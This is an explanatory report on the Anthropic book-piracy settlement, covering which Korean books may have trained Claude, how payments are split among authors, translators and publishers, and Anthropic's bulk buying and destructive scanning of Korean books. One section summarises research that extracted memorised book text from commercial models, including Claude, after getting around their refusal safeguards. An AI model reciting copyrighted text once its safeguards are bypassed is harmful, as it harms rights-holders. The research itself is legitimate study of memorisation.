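A listing doesn't prove that a book trained Claude. The mistake is understandable, because class members gave up their past claims over training as well as downloading, but giving up a claim doesn't show that it was true. As the Authors Guild points out, Alsup certified the class only for piracy, so his ruling on training applies only to the three writers who sued. Their lawyers had proposed a class for pirated books "whether or not used to train LLMs" (large language models). The class they proposed for scanned books, which Alsup rejected, did require use in training.

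"Anthropic trained Claude on this book" combines several claims, each of which could be true without the next:

1. The book was in a pirate library that Anthropic downloaded.
2. Anthropic kept the book in its central library.
3. Anthropic chose the book for a training set.
4. Anthropic used that training set for a model it sold to the public.

### Downloading and storage

The Works List is good evidence for the first claim, because the lawyers compiled it from the downloaded files. Their matching program may have made a few mistakes, but nobody has reported one involving a Korean book.

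The list does not show what Anthropic did with a file after downloading it. The main source on that is Alsup's June 2025 fair use order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He found that Anthropic planned to "store everything forever" and that it never deleted a pirated book from its library, even after deciding not to train on it. Some evidence suggests the company removed empty files and duplicates early on, but removing a duplicate still leaves a copy of the book. A listed Korean novel was therefore almost certainly in the central library.

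Anthropic had asked Alsup to rule in its favour on fair use without a trial, and a judge deciding such a request has to resolve doubts about the facts in favour of the other side. His account of the library is the best available, but Anthropic never had to answer it in front of a jury.

### How Anthropic chose books for training

Anthropic did not train every model on the whole library. According to the District Court's order, engineers first looked through the collection, with software or by opening individual books, to find out the books' languages and subjects and whether the authors were famous. They then copied the groups of books they thought would work best, tested the effect of using more, fewer or different books, and revised their choices. Anthropic called the resulting combination of books and other texts a "data mix".

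The engineers copied each chosen book several times. They made a working copy from the library file, then a cleaned copy without page numbers, headers and other repetitive text. If a book appeared twice in the set, they could delete the extra copy. They then converted the text into tokens, which are short sequences of characters represented by numbers, and copied the tokens repeatedly during training, when a model picks up statistical relationships between fragments of text across an enormous number of documents. The three writers argued that the finished model also contained a compressed copy of each book, and Alsup assumed this was true for the purposes of his ruling.

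Alsup wrote that Anthropic had trained various models on portions of the pirated collections Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi, including at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi. He also wrote that "not every book Anthropic pirated was used to train LLMs". The only authors he discussed individually were the three who had sued. At least one book by each had gone through every stage, from the library to a trained model.

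The Korean novels would have been good candidates for training. They were in English, mostly from large publishers, and Han Kang had already won the International Booker Prize when Anthropic downloaded its files. Alsup accepted that the company especially valued well-written books, including novels with captivating stories, but many other books in the library also fit that description.

Anthropic has not said how many books it used to train each model, so the odds that it used a particular novel cannot be calculated. It had millions of pirated and scanned books to choose from. According to Alsup, a model trained only on books would need millions of them, and one trained mainly on other text would still need hundreds of thousands.

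### Anthropic's statement about its commercial models

In a single sentence in the part of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* that deals with the release, Anthropic asserts that the training data for its "commercially released" language models included nothing from LibGen or PiLiMi.

The sentence begins "Anthropic represents", which in a contract means the company formally asserts something as fact. A false representation can give the other side grounds to challenge an agreement, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be accurate. The class lawyers relied on the statement when they explained the deal to authors. In slides for an Authors Guild webinar in October 2025, Geman and Nath wrote that Anthropic had "certified" it. But no trial tested the statement, and the National Law Review's account of the final approval attributes it to Anthropic, not to the court.

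It can be true alongside Alsup's finding that Anthropic trained models on portions of LibGen and PiLiMi if the company never sold those models. Alsup cited evidence that Anthropic had tested groups of pirated books to see how they affected training, and that for legal reasons it later became "not so gung ho about" using them. But he did not identify the models, and he described the books as training material for "Claude and its precursors". The explanation is plausible, but the public evidence cannot confirm it.

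If the statement is accurate, Anthropic did not use the files that put the Korean books on the Works List to train any version of Claude it had sold by September 2025. This makes 이데일리's report doubtful as well as unproven. Anthropic could still have trained Claude on other copies of the same novels.

### What the statement leaves open

Another copy would most likely come from the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned. The statement does not cover the scans, and the agreement lets Anthropic keep them. The scans could overlap considerably with the pirated books, since Anthropic pirated six of the plaintiffs' nine books in the case and later bought and scanned all nine. The plaintiffs are a small sample of three American authors, but novels from Knopf and Penguin are also easy to buy second-hand in the United States, so some of the Korean titles may well be among the scans.

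Anthropic also said nothing in the statement about Books3, the first pirated collection it downloaded. Books3 dates from 2020, and eight of the ten confirmed Korean titles had American editions before then, so the collection could have included those eight.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, about a year before it started buying books in bulk to scan, so the first version did not learn from those scans. By Anthropic's account, it did not learn from LibGen or PiLiMi copies either. If it learned from complete books, Books3 is one of the few known sources left, along with copies on the open web.

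The phrase "commercially released" leaves out any model that Anthropic used only internally. An author may reasonably object to that use as well, and an internal model can influence a product. Engineers could use one to learn which kinds of books improve a model's writing, and Alsup described experiments of this kind. They could also use one to generate text for training another model. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this with a model trained on pirated books, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

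Claude could also have learned about a novel without training on a copy of it, because reviews, interviews and academic articles describe the plots of well-known books and quote from them. Alsup mentioned that Anthropic might have copied parts of the plaintiffs' books from such sources, but neither side asked him to rule on it.

### What Claude's knowledge of a novel shows

Claude can probably summarize *The Vegetarian* well, but this is very weak evidence that Anthropic trained it on the novel, because so many people have written about the book. Asking Claude whether it has read the novel does not help either. A language model has no list of its training texts to check, so its answer may be a guess.

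Long passages of exact text are much better evidence. Two people can describe the same plot in similar terms, but a model is extremely unlikely to produce a hundred consecutive words of a novel by chance. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *Extracting books from production language models* to infer that a passage was in a model's training data. They don't infer that the whole book was included unless they recover almost all of it, since a model could have learned one page from a quotation.

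Even the full text of a book would not show where the developer got it, because a scanned copy of *Human Acts* and a pirated one contain practically the same words.

### Tests of memorised books

Researchers first found large amounts of memorised text in open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as heavily as the researchers' most pessimistic estimates. Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders can only send them questions and the companies try to stop them from reciting copyrighted text.

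In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues got four commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to reproduce text from books. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards. To exclude coincidences, they counted only nearly identical passages of at least 100 words.

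Researchers recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude. They recovered 76.8 percent of it from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. Claude also reproduced more than 94 percent of George Orwell's *1984* and of two out-of-copyright classics.

Those were the extreme cases. Most of the tests recovered no more than 10 percent of a book, even though the researchers had mainly picked titles that a Llama model was known to have memorised heavily. They could not begin extracting one of the 13 books, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, from any of the models. They also tried a novel published too recently for the models to have trained on it, and that failed as expected.

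The study is direct evidence that a commercial version of Claude learned the text of at least a few famous books. It does not contradict Anthropic's statement, because the company could have trained Claude on scanned copies, Books3 or copies from the web. None of the 13 books was Korean.

Two of the Korean titles, Han Kang's *Human Acts* and *The Vegetarian*, were among 81 books tested in a different experiment, which did not include Claude. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 extra training, known as fine-tuning, in expanding plot summaries into full passages. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models began to reproduce text from books by other authors.

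The fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, and the longest passages were more than 460 words. In this part of the experiment, they reproduced an average of about 49 percent of each of the 51 books by authors other than Murakami, including Han's. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7 percent across all 81 books.

But these percentages cannot be compared with Claude's. Liu and colleagues counted any matching run of five words or more, and about three-quarters of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6 percent was in runs of 50 words or more. Their checks showed that chance could not explain the overall result, but a high score for one novel could still come mostly from short phrases.

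The researchers also tried to find out where the models got the text. About 90 percent of the passages longer than 150 words did not appear word for word in two huge collections of web pages, which they took as a sign that the developers had trained on complete books. But when they ignored punctuation and capitalization, the share of missing passages fell to about 13 percent, so the web could have supplied most of the passages. All but one of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, but LibGen is so large that the same would be true of most well-known novels.

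When the researchers tested *The Vegetarian*, Gemini often returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped to avoid reciting a source. Google's filter had evidently recognised the text. The researchers concluded that Google keeps a copy of the book for comparison, which seems likely but is not evidence about Anthropic.

The three models tended to memorise the same books to a similar degree, which the researchers attributed to shared training data. Anthropic says it excluded two of the main pirate libraries from its commercial models, so its training data may include different books from its competitors'. The finding therefore doesn't show that Claude has also memorised Han's novels.

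### Why it is hard to test Claude on the Korean books

Researchers could repeat the test on Claude with the Korean titles. The Harry Potter run cost about $120, so a university could afford to test 21 books. The researchers would need the English editions, because they would be looking for the translator's words, Deborah Smith's or Chi-Young Kim's, rather than the Korean author's.

If Claude produced page after page of Smith's translation, that would be strong evidence that the English text was in its training data. It would not show whether the text came from a pirated copy, which is what the settlement was about.

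A negative result would show very little, because safeguards might have blocked the text or the model might have trained on the book without memorising it. Liu and colleagues, who measured popularity by the number of ratings on the book website Goodreads, found that models memorised popular books much more heavily. A test would therefore be more likely to detect *The Vegetarian* than Kim Soom's *One Left*, even if Anthropic had trained Claude on both.

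Older models also become unavailable. By the end of November 2025, users could no longer select Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's app. Testing a current model would not show what an earlier one had learned, and Books3 matters most for the 2023 versions.

### The record that would settle the matter

Anthropic has better evidence of which books it used for training than any outsider could collect. During the lawsuit it gave the writers' lawyers a spreadsheet showing what was in the data mixes for various models, but in April 2025 it demanded the spreadsheet back. The two sides were still arguing about this in June, when Alsup complained in the District Court's order that Anthropic "has resisted putting into the record" which copies it had used for training. The parties agreed to settle two months later.

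If the spreadsheet describes the mixes by collection, with entries such as "part of LibGen", an author would also need to know which books were in that part. Anthropic downloaded catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs with the two pirate libraries and made its own catalogue of the scanned books, so it should be able to match books to these entries. A full answer for each Korean title would list every copy Anthropic held, the training sets that included one, and the models it trained on those sets.

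The settlement could make some of this harder to reconstruct. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* gave Anthropic 30 days from the final judgment to destroy the pirated files, unless another legal duty required it to keep them. The requirement covers the books themselves, so Anthropic can keep the spreadsheet and other records of what it used.

Anthropic could publish those records voluntarily. Otherwise, the best chance of getting them is probably through one of the new lawsuits by authors who opted out, where a judge could order the company to hand them over. The public might still not see them, because courts often let companies keep such documents confidential.

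## Who is paid for a translated book, and how much

Each claimed book on the Works List earns the same amount, regardless of its sales, its prizes or whether Anthropic used it for training. The total should be about $3,150 per book, or about $66,000 for all 21 Korean books. JND, the settlement administrator, began paying the first $2,203.56 per book in late November 2026. The owners of each book have to share its payment, and a translated novel can involve an author, a translator, an agent and publishers in two countries.

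### From $1.5 billion to $2,203.56

Dividing $1.5 billion equally among the 482,460 listed books would give about $3,109 per book. Costs lower that figure, while unclaimed books and interest raise it.

The costs come to about $122.5 million, or 8 percent of the fund. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed $101,561,111 for the lawyers' fees, $2,635,197 for expenses they had already paid, $45,000 for the three class representatives, and a reserve of $18,220,000 for future costs. The reserve is largely for JND, which expected to charge about $15 million. The lawyers need the judge's permission to spend any of the reserve, and any unspent money should eventually go to the owners.

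Unclaimed books leave more money for the others, because Anthropic gets nothing back. The class lawyers' *Status Report* (2026), filed on 2 September, gives a final count of 449,731 claimed books, or 93.2 percent of the list, up from 440,490 in April.

In the same report, the lawyers worked out the first instalment. They expected the fund to contain about $1,083 million by mid-November, made up of three of Anthropic's four payments ($1,050 million) and about $33 million in interest. Since those payments made up 70 percent of the $1.5 billion, the lawyers deducted 70 percent of their fee.

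| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected balance in mid-November 2026 | $1,083,000,000 |
| 70 percent of the lawyers' fee | −$71,092,778 |
| Expenses already paid | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for future costs | −$18,220,000 |
| Class representatives | −$45,000 |
| Left for the owners | $991,007,025 |
| Per book, for 449,731 books | $2,203.56 |

By the same method, the second instalment should be about $933 per book, bringing the total to $3,136. Anthropic's last payment is $450 million, from which the lawyers will take the remaining 30 percent of their fee, about $30.5 million. Anthropic also owes interest on this payment from September 2025, and every $10 million of interest adds about $22 per book, so $3,150 is a fairly cautious estimate of the total.

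The novelist Courtney Milan arrived at $3,127.28 in a calculation that Writer Beware published in July. She used April's count of claimed books and left out the interest. With the final count, her method gives $3,063.

### When the money arrives

PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) reported that the lawyers first promised payments by 15 November, then in October moved the date to the week of 23 November. Faisal (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the money was reaching authors that week and that the first round covered nearly 450,000 books. But that figure is the number of claimed books, and JND left those whose owners disagreed about the split out of the first round.

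Anthropic originally had until 25 September 2027 to make its last payment, but certain funding events bring the date forward, including its stock market listing on 19 November 2026. The Authors Guild says the payment is due within 30 days of the listing, so by around 19 December. Anthropic had not paid when the Guild updated its guide on 23 November, and on 28 November Faisal still described the payment as due. Once the money is in the fund, the Guild expects JND to pay the second instalment quickly.

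### The equal split

For trade and university press books, half of each payment goes to the author's side and half to the publisher's by default. All ten confirmed Korean titles are in these categories. Textbooks have no default split because their contracts vary too much.

If everyone who claims a book accepts the default split, JND pays them without asking for a contract. An owner whose contract sets a different share could claim that share instead, but had to supply evidence.

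The settlement uses an equal split because many publishing contracts divide money from copyright lawsuits that way. It also saves JND from reading hundreds of thousands of contracts. Many authors still resent the split. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* includes the publishers' half among the objections its members raised. Writer Beware called the 50% figure somewhat arbitrary and estimated that one publisher, Bloomsbury, would receive about $21 million for its 14,087 listed titles.

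The default is reasonable for an author whose contract has such a clause. It suits translated books less well because the author and translator may have to share one half while the publisher keeps the other.

A sole owner receives the full amount. This could be an author who self-published the book, or one whose publisher had returned the rights. According to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Q&A*, the publisher's half belongs to whichever company held the exclusive rights when Anthropic made its copies in 2021 and 2022. Hachette Book Group applied the same test to its own claims. A Korean author whose American publisher returned the rights in 2019 could therefore claim the publisher's half too, but one who got them back in 2024 could not.

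### How the owners settle a disagreement

In September 2026 JND sent each claimant a summary of all the claims on their books, showing the percentage each person or company wanted. Claimants had 30 days to respond, which JND later extended to 60. On 13 November JND told them which books it was about to pay for, and they had another week to object. If the claimants disagree about a book, none of them is paid for it until they settle the dispute.

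This could easily happen with a translation. If the author, the translator and the publisher each claimed 50 percent, their claims would add up to 150 percent, and JND would hold back the payment.

The claimants first try to agree among themselves, with JND's help. In *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps*, the Textbook & Academic Authors Association (TAA) reports little sign that authors are reaching agreements and says it could not tell what help JND was providing. But TAA mainly represents textbook authors, some of whose publishers have claimed 85 to 100 percent of the money. Novelists may find it easier to agree, since most start from the equal split.

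If the talks fail, a claimant can ask for a ruling from the special master, a lawyer the court appointed to decide these disputes. Judge Alsup at first turned down Theodore Cheng, the lawyers' candidate, because Cheng had given too little detail about his qualifications and wanted $1,000 an hour (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice and Special Master*, 2025). Alsup appointed Cheng to the role later that month.

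The court's orders make the decisions of the special master, Cheng, final, with no right of appeal, although the legal blog Scrivener's Error (2026) describes him as making recommendations to the judge. Two class members objected that he would favour publishers and that the process gave authors' agents no role, but Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled them. Cheng's procedure was still not final as of 18 November, according to TAA. Owners who can't agree may have to wait well into 2027.

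### Who can claim for a translated novel

Class members can be legal or beneficial owners. A legal owner holds the exclusive right to reproduce a listed book. A beneficial owner once held that right and transferred it in return for royalties.

The American publisher is usually the legal owner. Penguin Random House published five of the ten confirmed Korean titles, including all three by Han Kang. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* explains that a claim depends on the right to reproduce a book in the United States. A British publisher of the same translation therefore has no claim unless it had an interest in the American rights.

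A Korean author typically keeps the copyright in the original novel and grants an American publisher the exclusive right to publish it in English in return for royalties. This makes the author a beneficial owner.

The original author probably has a claim to payment, because the English edition of a novel reproduces the author's plot, characters and scenes, and the publisher needed the author's permission for that. Someone could object that the listed book is the translation and the author never owned the translator's English wording. The Authors Guild uses similar reasoning about contributors to an anthology, who never owned the copyright in the collection. The Guild doesn't directly answer the objection about translations. It says only that JND or the special master may have to sort out overlapping interests, including those of the original author.

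The court's notice does not mention translators, so the Authors Guild's advice is the best guide. The Guild says translators can claim if their contract entitles them to royalties from the English edition, but not if they received only a fixed fee.

Under this rule, a translator with a royalty clause qualifies even if the book sold too few copies to earn any royalties, while a translator who did the same work for a larger fixed fee gets nothing. A translator whose only income from a book was a grant from LTI Korea would probably have no claim either. US law also lets a publisher commission a translation as a "work made for hire", and then the publisher owns the English text from the start.

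The notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excludes anyone who has only a derivative-works right in a listed book, such as a film company with the rights to adapt *The Vegetarian*. This exclusion does not cover a translator with royalties, even though a translation is a derivative work, because the listed book is the translation and the translator has an interest in copies of that text.

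**The Korean publisher.** Changbi's right to publish *The Vegetarian* in Korean does not give it a claim to money for the English edition. Its position would be stronger if it had acquired the foreign rights itself and licensed them to the American publisher for royalties. A Korean publisher that only sells foreign rights on an author's behalf acts more like an agent. It may be entitled to part of what the author receives, depending on their contract.

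Agents do not own rights in the books they sell, and the Authors Guild says the payment is for the author and the publisher. An agent may still be able to charge commission on the author's share if the agent's contract with the author covers money from lawsuits. Alsup ruled that class members must sign their claims personally, so neither an agent nor LTI Korea could have filed a claim in an author's place.

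### What *The Vegetarian* might earn

Han Kang's and Deborah Smith's contracts are not public, so the figures in each row below are based on three assumptions: a total of $3,150, an equal split between the two sides, and valid claims from everyone entitled to a share.

| Assumption | Penguin Random House | Han Kang | Deborah Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith received only a fixed fee | $1,575 | $1,575 | $0 |
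| Smith earns royalties, and she and Han share equally | $1,575 | $787.50 | $787.50 |
| Smith earns royalties, and she and Han share in the ratio of their royalty rates, assumed to be 2 and 8 percent | $1,575 | $1,260 | $315 |

The second row follows the settlement's rule for books with several authors, who share their half equally unless they specify otherwise. The third row may be closer to what the two contracts imply, but Han or Smith would have had to ask for that split.

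On the first assumption, Han's share of the first instalment would be $1,101.78, with the rest to follow after Anthropic's last payment.

Han might not keep all of it. Claimants outside the United States may have to pay US withholding tax, at a standard rate of 30 percent. TAA advises them to send JND a W-8BEN form with their own country's tax number. The tax treaty with South Korea limits the rate to 10 percent for literary royalties, but the US tax authorities may not treat a settlement payment as a royalty. If Han paid 10 percent in tax and her agent took 20 percent in commission, she would keep $1,102.50 on the first assumption and $551.25 on the second.

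Han might therefore receive a total of about $1,650 to $4,725 for her three listed books. Such sums are small for a Nobel laureate but could matter more to a translator or a less famous novelist.

### What happens to an author who missed the deadline

An author who first heard of the settlement from LTI Korea in October, after the 30 March claim deadline, may still receive money. This depends mainly on what the book's other owners did before the deadline.

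The best case is that the American publisher claimed the book and named the author. The claim form required publishers to give any contact details they had for other owners, unless they had already done so. If the publisher accepted the equal split, JND should send the author a cheque for the other half. The notice originally stated this as a firm promise, but Alsup had the lawyers soften similar wording in other versions. Under his November 2025 order, owners who did not claim receive only what the claims process gives them and cannot challenge it.

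The order also confirmed that people named by another claimant would get a second chance to file. JND appears to have contacted some of them in the spring. On 29 April it sent a "non-filing claimant notice" to Donald Passman, an American lawyer and author, whose later request to leave the settlement reached the judge. Korean authors may have received the same notice, or JND may have sent it to an agent or Korean publisher that handles their foreign royalties.

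Even at this stage, authors forfeit their share if JND can't reach them or they don't reply after reasonable efforts to contact them. The Authors Guild warns that JND may also reallocate the money from cheques that are still uncashed after 18 months.

It is less clear who would get a forfeited share. According to the notice, JND may redistribute it among "other eligible claimants", which could mean the other owners of the same book or the whole class. The Guild says that if only one of two co-authors files, that co-author may receive the entire author's share. By the same logic, a translator who claimed on time could receive the Korean author's share as well as their own.

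If nobody claimed the book, its owners receive nothing but are still bound by the settlement. This is true of about 31,000 listed books, and the money their owners would have received goes to the owners of claimed books. If money is left after JND has paid every valid claim, JND will normally make a further payment to class members. Any final balance too small to distribute could go to charity with the court's approval.

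### Whether the court accepts late claims

In September, Class Counsel told the judge that JND had received requests to claim after the deadline from "a small number of Class Members" and promised to send them to her within two weeks. The lawyers evidently thought she might accept some, because they warned that late claims could change the figure of $2,203.56. It had not changed by late November, which suggests that few if any late claims had succeeded by then, although a handful would have changed it by only a few cents.

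The academic publisher Springer Nature tells authors on its help page *How do I check the status of the Anthropic settlement?* that it can no longer assist with new claims.

Martínez-Olguín's rulings on people who tried to leave the settlement late give some idea of how she might treat late claims. She asked whether they had shown "excusable neglect", a good reason for missing the deadline. She found that Passman had not, because JND had written to him three times at the correct address. But she accepted a late request from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline, could not understand the English notice and then had a stroke.

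A Korean novelist who never received a notice, or could not read it, is in a partly similar position to Esquivel. The notice mentions French and Spanish versions but no Korean one. But Esquivel's request was seven weeks late, while a Korean author who first acted in October would have been more than six months late. The judge refused Passman partly on the ground that allowing requests months after the deadline would undermine the settlement's finality.

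The argument for accepting late claims is stronger than the one for accepting late opt-outs, because late claims do little harm to anyone else. Even if nobody had claimed any of the 21 Korean books, adding all of them now would reduce the payment for each of the other books by about 15 cents. If the publisher has already claimed a book, a late claim from its author would not change the payments for other books.

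### Whether the Korean authors had already claimed

It is not publicly known whether any of the Korean authors filed a claim before the deadline. Some may have first heard of the settlement from LTI Korea's notice, but others have American publishers or agents who could have told them in 2025.

Someone has probably filed a claim for most of the books. If the 21 books were typical of the Works List, only one or two would have no claim. The large American publishers that published most of the confirmed titles also had a strong reason to file, since each had many listed books. But a publisher's claim does not mean that the author filed one too, and publishers could not file on an author's behalf.

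An author can find out most quickly by asking the publisher whether it filed a claim and whom it named, and then contacting JND. People with a claim number can also look up their payments and any disagreements in the Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Allocation and Payment Summary Portal*.

Alsup ordered that the final awards, including the recipients' names, be public records, with only bank details and personal contact information removed. The public may eventually be able to check whether Han Kang, Deborah Smith or only Penguin Random House received money for *The Vegetarian*.

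## The Korean-language books bought for scanning

While LTI Korea was contacting authors about pirated translations, South Korean newspapers reported that Anthropic had bought perhaps 410,000 printed books in the original Korean. If the estimate is right, the purchase was almost as large as the Works List, and it probably affected far more Korean writers than the settlement did. But the settlement pays only for pirated files, so writers get nothing from it for these books.

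### The shipments from Busan

Woongjin Booxen, South Korea's largest book wholesaler, sold the books. It shipped them from the port of Busan to Better World Books, an American bookseller that Anthropic had hired to find and deliver books. JoongAng Ilbo's *AI企業が「図書ハンティング」…韓国語の書籍80トンがアンソロピックに渡る（1）*, published on 17 October 2026, traced the cargo to Long Beach, Los Angeles and Tacoma. The newspaper found five purchases between March 2025 and June 2026, weighing about 80 tons in total. It estimated the total at about 200,000 new books, roughly the number of titles South Korean publishers release in three years.

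Two days later, JoongAng Ilbo's *アンソロピックが購入した韓国語の書籍、さらに80トンあった* raised the total to 165.69 tons, or about 410,000 books. That would be enough for one copy of every title published in South Korea over six or seven years.

The weights come from shipping records, which the newspaper found through the trade-data services ImportKey and Panjiva. The numbers of books are estimates. In an article about similar shipments from Europe, The Korea Daily's *Anthropic Used Books* (2026) assumed an average of 400 grams per book, and both of JoongAng's Korean totals imply about the same weight. A different assumption changes the result considerably:

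| Average weight of a book | Books in 80 tons | Books in 165.69 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 300 grams | 267,000 | 552,000 |
| 400 grams | 200,000 | 414,000 |
| 500 grams | 160,000 | 331,000 |

Shipping weights usually include boxes and pallets, so the true numbers may be a little lower. The number of different titles could be lower still, because the records do not show how many copies of each book Woongjin Booxen sent.

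조's report for Newsis counted boxes instead, with 864 in a first shipment in March 2025, 744 more that month, 641 in July 2025 and 864 in June 2026. That makes 3,113 boxes in four shipments, while JoongAng found five shipments. If those four made up four-fifths of the first 80 tons, each box weighed about 20 kilograms and held about 50 books. This is normal for a carton of books, so the two reports are reasonably consistent. Neither the box counts nor this calculation covers the second 80 tons.

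### What the records show about Anthropic

These figures come mainly from the bill of lading, a carrier's receipt for a cargo. It lists the sender, recipient, ports, weight and a brief description of the goods, but not the book titles or what the recipient plans to do with them.

The records show that Woongjin Booxen sent books to Better World Books. Better World Books also sells to the public, so a delivery there doesn't prove that anyone scanned the books.

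The link to Anthropic depends on other evidence, the best of which comes from the seller, Woongjin Booxen. The company told Newsis that it had signed a contract with Anthropic in 2024 and supplied books in 2025, but refused to say how many, citing the terms of the contract. Its statement confirms that Anthropic was the customer but does not confirm JoongAng's totals.

According to The Korea Daily, the British branch of Better World Books sent 13.748 tons of used books to the United States in February 2026 and 12.703 tons in April. They went to Datamation, a company Anthropic had hired to scan books. No published record shows that Datamation received the Korean books, though it seems likely. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic has trained a model on them.

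Woongjin Booxen said it had considered the contract an ordinary export deal. It already supplied foreign companies, and it told Newsis that AI training was not a familiar issue in 2024. It has since turned down an inquiry from another company and says it will avoid selling books that could end up with AI companies.

That account is believable for the decision to sign in 2024, but less so for the June 2026 shipment. By then, Alsup's ruling had been public for a year, and newspapers had been writing about Anthropic's scanning programme since January. Woongjin Booxen also spoke only of supplying books in 2025, which leaves the 2026 shipment unexplained.

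Anthropic and Better World Books do not appear to have commented publicly on the Korean purchases.

### Project Panama

Anthropic internally called its programme of buying and scanning books Project Panama. A planning document described it as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world". The Washington Post made the name widely known in January 2026, after a judge unsealed more than 4,000 pages of documents from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic expanded the project in early 2024 and spent tens of millions of dollars on it, according to the newspaper's podcast episode *The quest to ‘destructively scan’ all the world’s books* (2026).

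The fair use order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the project began. In February 2024, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had managed partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey asked a few large publishers about licensing their books for AI training but did not pursue the talks. His team then approached distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk. Woongjin Booxen's contract dates from the same year.

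Anthropic's contractors processed the books in four steps:

1. Better World Books or another supplier collected the books and delivered them to a scanning company.
2. The scanning company cut off the spines with a hydraulic guillotine, leaving loose pages that a machine could scan quickly.
3. It scanned every page and sent Anthropic a digital file of the book with searchable text.
4. It disposed of the paper.

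The Korea Daily cites a court document in which Datamation offered to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months. At that pace, it could have scanned 410,000 Korean books in roughly five weeks to five months.

Anthropic wrote in its planning document for the project, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this," Landymore reported for the technology site Futurism. Some employees were uneasy about the project. According to Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know*, they recognised that cutting up books to feed an AI model would look like a literal version of what critics accused the industry of doing. The secrecy was embarrassing when it came out, but it did not affect whether the scanning was lawful.

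### Why the judge allowed the scanning

Alsup's reasons for allowing the scanning did not depend on training, so scanning a book Anthropic had bought could be lawful even if the company never trained a model on it.

He first argued that Anthropic had bought its printed copies "fair and square" and could dispose of them as it liked, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). US law generally gives the buyer of a book the right to resell it, lend it or throw it away. The US Supreme Court held in *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013) that this right also covers copies lawfully printed abroad, so it would cover books lawfully printed in South Korea.

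Owning a book does not normally include the right to copy it, however, and scanning makes a copy. Alsup therefore went through the four fair use factors:

- **Purpose.** The scan was a "mere format change" that saved storage space and made the text searchable. He considered this transformative.
- **Nature of the work.** The plaintiffs' books were creative enough for this factor to count against Anthropic.
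- **Amount copied.** Anthropic had copied entire books, but replacing a printed book with a digital one requires all of it.
- **Effect on the market.** He treated this as neutral. According to the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he found that changing the format did not take anything the authors were entitled to, since Anthropic did not distribute the scans.

Destroying the printed books helped Anthropic. Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) identifies this as a key consideration because the digital copy replaced the printed one and the number of copies did not increase. A company that scanned its books and then donated them to a library would have found this argument harder to make, although a judge might still have accepted it.

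The same reasoning seems to cover the Korean books, since it doesn't depend on a book's language or the author's nationality. If an American contractor scanned them in the United States, US law would normally apply to the scanning, whatever South Korean law says about copying for training. But Alsup ruled on books by three American authors, and no court has considered the Korean purchases.

He also left some questions open, including whether Anthropic may make further copies from its library for purposes other than training. McDonald Hopkins' *Anthropic court case provides early guidance on fair use* instead lists whether Anthropic may keep scans that it does not use for training. That seems too broad, because the order accepts the digital copies as lawful replacements for the printed ones.

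### The objections

Authors object that Anthropic paid for a book to read and got something much more valuable, a text for building a commercial product. Publishers can charge separately for a licence to train AI on a book, and Anthropic had briefly discussed such licences before it started buying in bulk. Alsup accepted that authors might have wanted to charge more for a digital copy than a printed one, but did not think copyright law guaranteed them the difference. He also refused to count lost licence fees for training as market harm. His refusal has some logic, because such fees exist only if the law requires a licence, which is the question a court has to answer.

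The objection about competing books is harder to dismiss. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of new ones, which may reduce sales of the originals. Alsup gave this no weight. Two days later, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* wrote that such harm could defeat a fair use defence in many cases, although the plaintiffs had not proved it. This disagreement matters more to Korean authors whose books Anthropic bought than to those on the Works List, because they lack the listed authors' piracy claim, which did not depend on whether training was lawful.

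The idea that one copy replaced another accurately describes the library file, but not the further copies Anthropic made for training. Those copies are lawful only if training itself is fair use, so an appeals court that disagreed with Alsup about training could reject them and still approve the scans.

Other critics care more about the destroyed books than about copyright. In August 2026, a US civic group asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to investigate (문, 2026, *앤트로픽, 책 수백만권 사재기해 절단까지…美시민단체 “FTC 조사해야”*). The concern, 이데일리 explained the same month, is that if rare and out-of-print books disappear, rich companies will have the only digital copies and later competitors will not be able to train on the same material.

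This is a weak objection to the Woongjin Booxen purchase. A wholesaler mainly sells books that are still in print, and destroying one copy of a novel that Kyobo stocks does not make the novel scarce. The objection is stronger against buying second-hand books by the container, since some may be among the last copies on the market. Even then, a competitor could often borrow a copy from a national library or a private owner, though probably not at the speed or scale that training requires.

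### Requests to other Korean booksellers

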